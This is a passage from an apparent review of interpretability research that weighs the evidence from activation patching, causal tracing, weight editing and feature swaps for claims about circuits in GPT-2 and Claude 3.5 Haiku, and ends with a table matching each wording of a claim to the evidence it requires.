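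Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2 on the IOI task. They trained a search to find a small set of connections that performs the task with every other connection set to zero, then repeated it with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With either set, the model chose the right name on every test sentence. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 connections. They then found 20 such sets. They also found a set with only three connections, and none of the three was indispensable to the search.

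Their own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the model's normal operation. When only the first set was removed, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. Nearly all of the second set remained, so it should have kept the model's answers right if it had been working in parallel. The 96 connections the sets share may have been essential, or the rest of the model may have interfered. The search may also have assembled a working circuit from parts that the intact model uses differently, since setting about 96% of the connections to zero puts the model in a highly unnatural state.

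The result is still a serious problem for the idea of a single circuit, because perfect accuracy and a small size do not single out one set of connections. Makou and colleagues are less pessimistic, because they found that circuits with different connections often do the same job. They suggest that a search samples from a family of interchangeable circuits, and they recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. In their later study of variance, Méloux and colleagues similarly describe a discovered circuit as a product of both the model and the procedure used to find it.

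For IOI, the evidence supports the claim that these 26 heads account for much of the model's choice between the names under mean ablation with ABC prompts. It supports the broad roles of the groups of heads better than the exact list of heads. It does not support the claim that these heads are the only circuit, or a complete one.

### "The fact is stored here"

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing, the form of denoising that corrupts the subject with noise, to study how a model recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Among the MLP layers, the middle ones had the largest effects, at the last token of the subject. They concluded that facts correspond to "localized, directly-editable computations". To support this, they edited the weights of a single middle MLP layer, which changed the model's answer to a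 question and to rephrased versions of it.

The conclusion combines a claim about where restoring an activation helps with a claim about where changing the weights works. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better at layers where restoration helps more. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer and the success of an edit there. They then compared two statistical models of edit success, one that used only the choice of edited layer and one that also used the tracing effect. Across several editing methods and definitions of success, adding the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance. Editing five layers at once, to match the number of places that causal tracing restores, made little difference.

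This comparison concerns differences between facts. If the middle layers were the best place to edit every fact, the first statistical model would already capture that. The comparison shows that when tracing points to layer 5 for one fact and layer 15 for another, the difference gives almost no information about where to edit each fact.

Differences in the estimand explain part of the mismatch. Causal tracing measures what a component can restore when the subject is corrupted, whereas an ordinary edit has to work when the subject is intact. Hase and colleagues also tested edits that had to make the model answer correctly despite the noise, so that editing and tracing shared a reference state. The variance explained by tracing rose from about 1.5% to 3%, a statistically significant increase that left most of the mismatch unexplained.

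A more basic reason is that an edit at some layer can change the answer even if the fact is not stored there. Information about the subject passes through many layers on its way to the output, and editing any of them can change what later layers receive. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, much as patching a dormant direction does, but not that the layer normally supplies it.

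The tracing result also depends on the type of corruption. Zhang and Nanda found a much lower peak when they replaced words instead of adding noise, so the sharpness of the original peak is partly due to the noise. The middle layers may still matter for recall.

By 2024 researchers were treating the gap between localization and editing as an established limitation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, cites it as an exception to the idea that people who only want to edit a model just need to find the components that affect its output. Localization can still help with editing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated the components that look up a fact from those that merely affect the output. Edits restricted to the lookup components held up better when the question took another form, and were harder to undo by retraining.

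A tracing peak in one layer has not held up as evidence that the fact is stored there. It is still reasonable to claim, more narrowly, that middle MLP layers help retrieve facts about a subject. Testing that claim requires evidence about what those layers compute as well as how much the output changes.

### "The model reasons in two steps"

Most of the evidence so far comes from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial model. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They concluded that it performs "two-hop" reasoning, first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas.

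They trained a separate network to rewrite the output of the model's MLP layers as a sum of learned features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. They then drew a graph of how the features active on this prompt influence one another. A group of features representing Texas lay between the features for Dallas and those that promote the answer "Austin". To test the graph, they replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". Replacing them with features for Georgia gave "Atlanta".

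The new answers are strong evidence because they are specific. In the IOI task, the model chooses between only two names, so almost any disruption from a patch can flip its answer. But a disruption is very unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state, and to do so for several places. A dormant pathway is therefore a poor explanation of the result, even though feature swaps put the model in internal states that no prompt produces.

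If the California features come from a prompt that also asks for a capital, they might carry some of the answer "Sacramento" as well as the state. One control would be to take them from text about California that has nothing to do with capitals. Another would be to insert them into a question about something else, such as a state's largest city. If the features represent the state, the answer should change to "Los Angeles".

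The swap is also more informative than testing each link in the chain separately. Mueller points out that dependence does not always carry over from one link to the next. In his example, taken from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it. So showing that Dallas activates the Texas features, and that those features affect the answer, would not show that the choice of city affects the answer through them. An experimenter can check the whole chain by giving the Texas features the values they take when the prompt mentions a city in another state, while leaving everything else as it was.

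Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut in their graph, a direct influence of the Dallas features on the answer that bypasses Texas. If the shortcut alone could produce "Austin", as in an OR gate, switching off the Texas features would change little and the two-step route would look unimportant. A swap avoids this problem because the shortcut still favours "Austin" while the inserted features favour "Sacramento". The change of answer shows that the two-step route outweighed the shortcut at the strength the experimenters used. It does not measure how much each route contributes when both favour the same answer. Reporting the logit difference between the two cities at several strengths would come closer to measuring this.

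The claim that the model represents the state and uses it to choose the capital on this prompt is therefore well supported, probably the best supported of the four. It is only weak evidence of how often the model works this way. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the model's reasoning may be simplest on those prompts.

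### What each wording requires

Joshi and colleagues match wordings to evidence using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. The table extends this idea to patching studies by listing what a researcher would have to assume or test before using each wording.

| Wording | What it requires | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| "This patch changed this metric on these prompts" | A correct calculation, with the starting run and the inserted activation stated | All 26 IOI heads under noising |
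| "This component helps the model do the task" | The same sign under noising and denoising, and with other reasonable corruptions | At most 12 of the 26 heads, with only one corruption tested |
| "This is one of the most important components" | A stable rank under the same changes, and joint patches to reveal backups | Ten of the 26 heads stay in the top 26 |
| "This component carries information about X" | Prompts that change X and nothing else, and patched states that the model processes normally | The position signal in the S-Inhibition Heads |
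| "The model uses X as an intermediate step" | Everything in the row above, a swap that changes the answer as X predicts, and a check that the inserted activation does not already contain the answer | Texas, on one prompt |
| "The model stores X here" | Evidence that the component supplies X and does not merely pass it on or control the output | Not established for facts in a single MLP layer |
| "This is a circuit for the task" | A stated ablation and metric, scores for individual prompts as well as the average, and knockouts of groups | The IOI circuit, in part |
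| "This is the mechanism" | Everything in the row above, success on new kinds of prompt, and a search for alternatives that finds none or finds only circuits that compute the same thing | None of the four |
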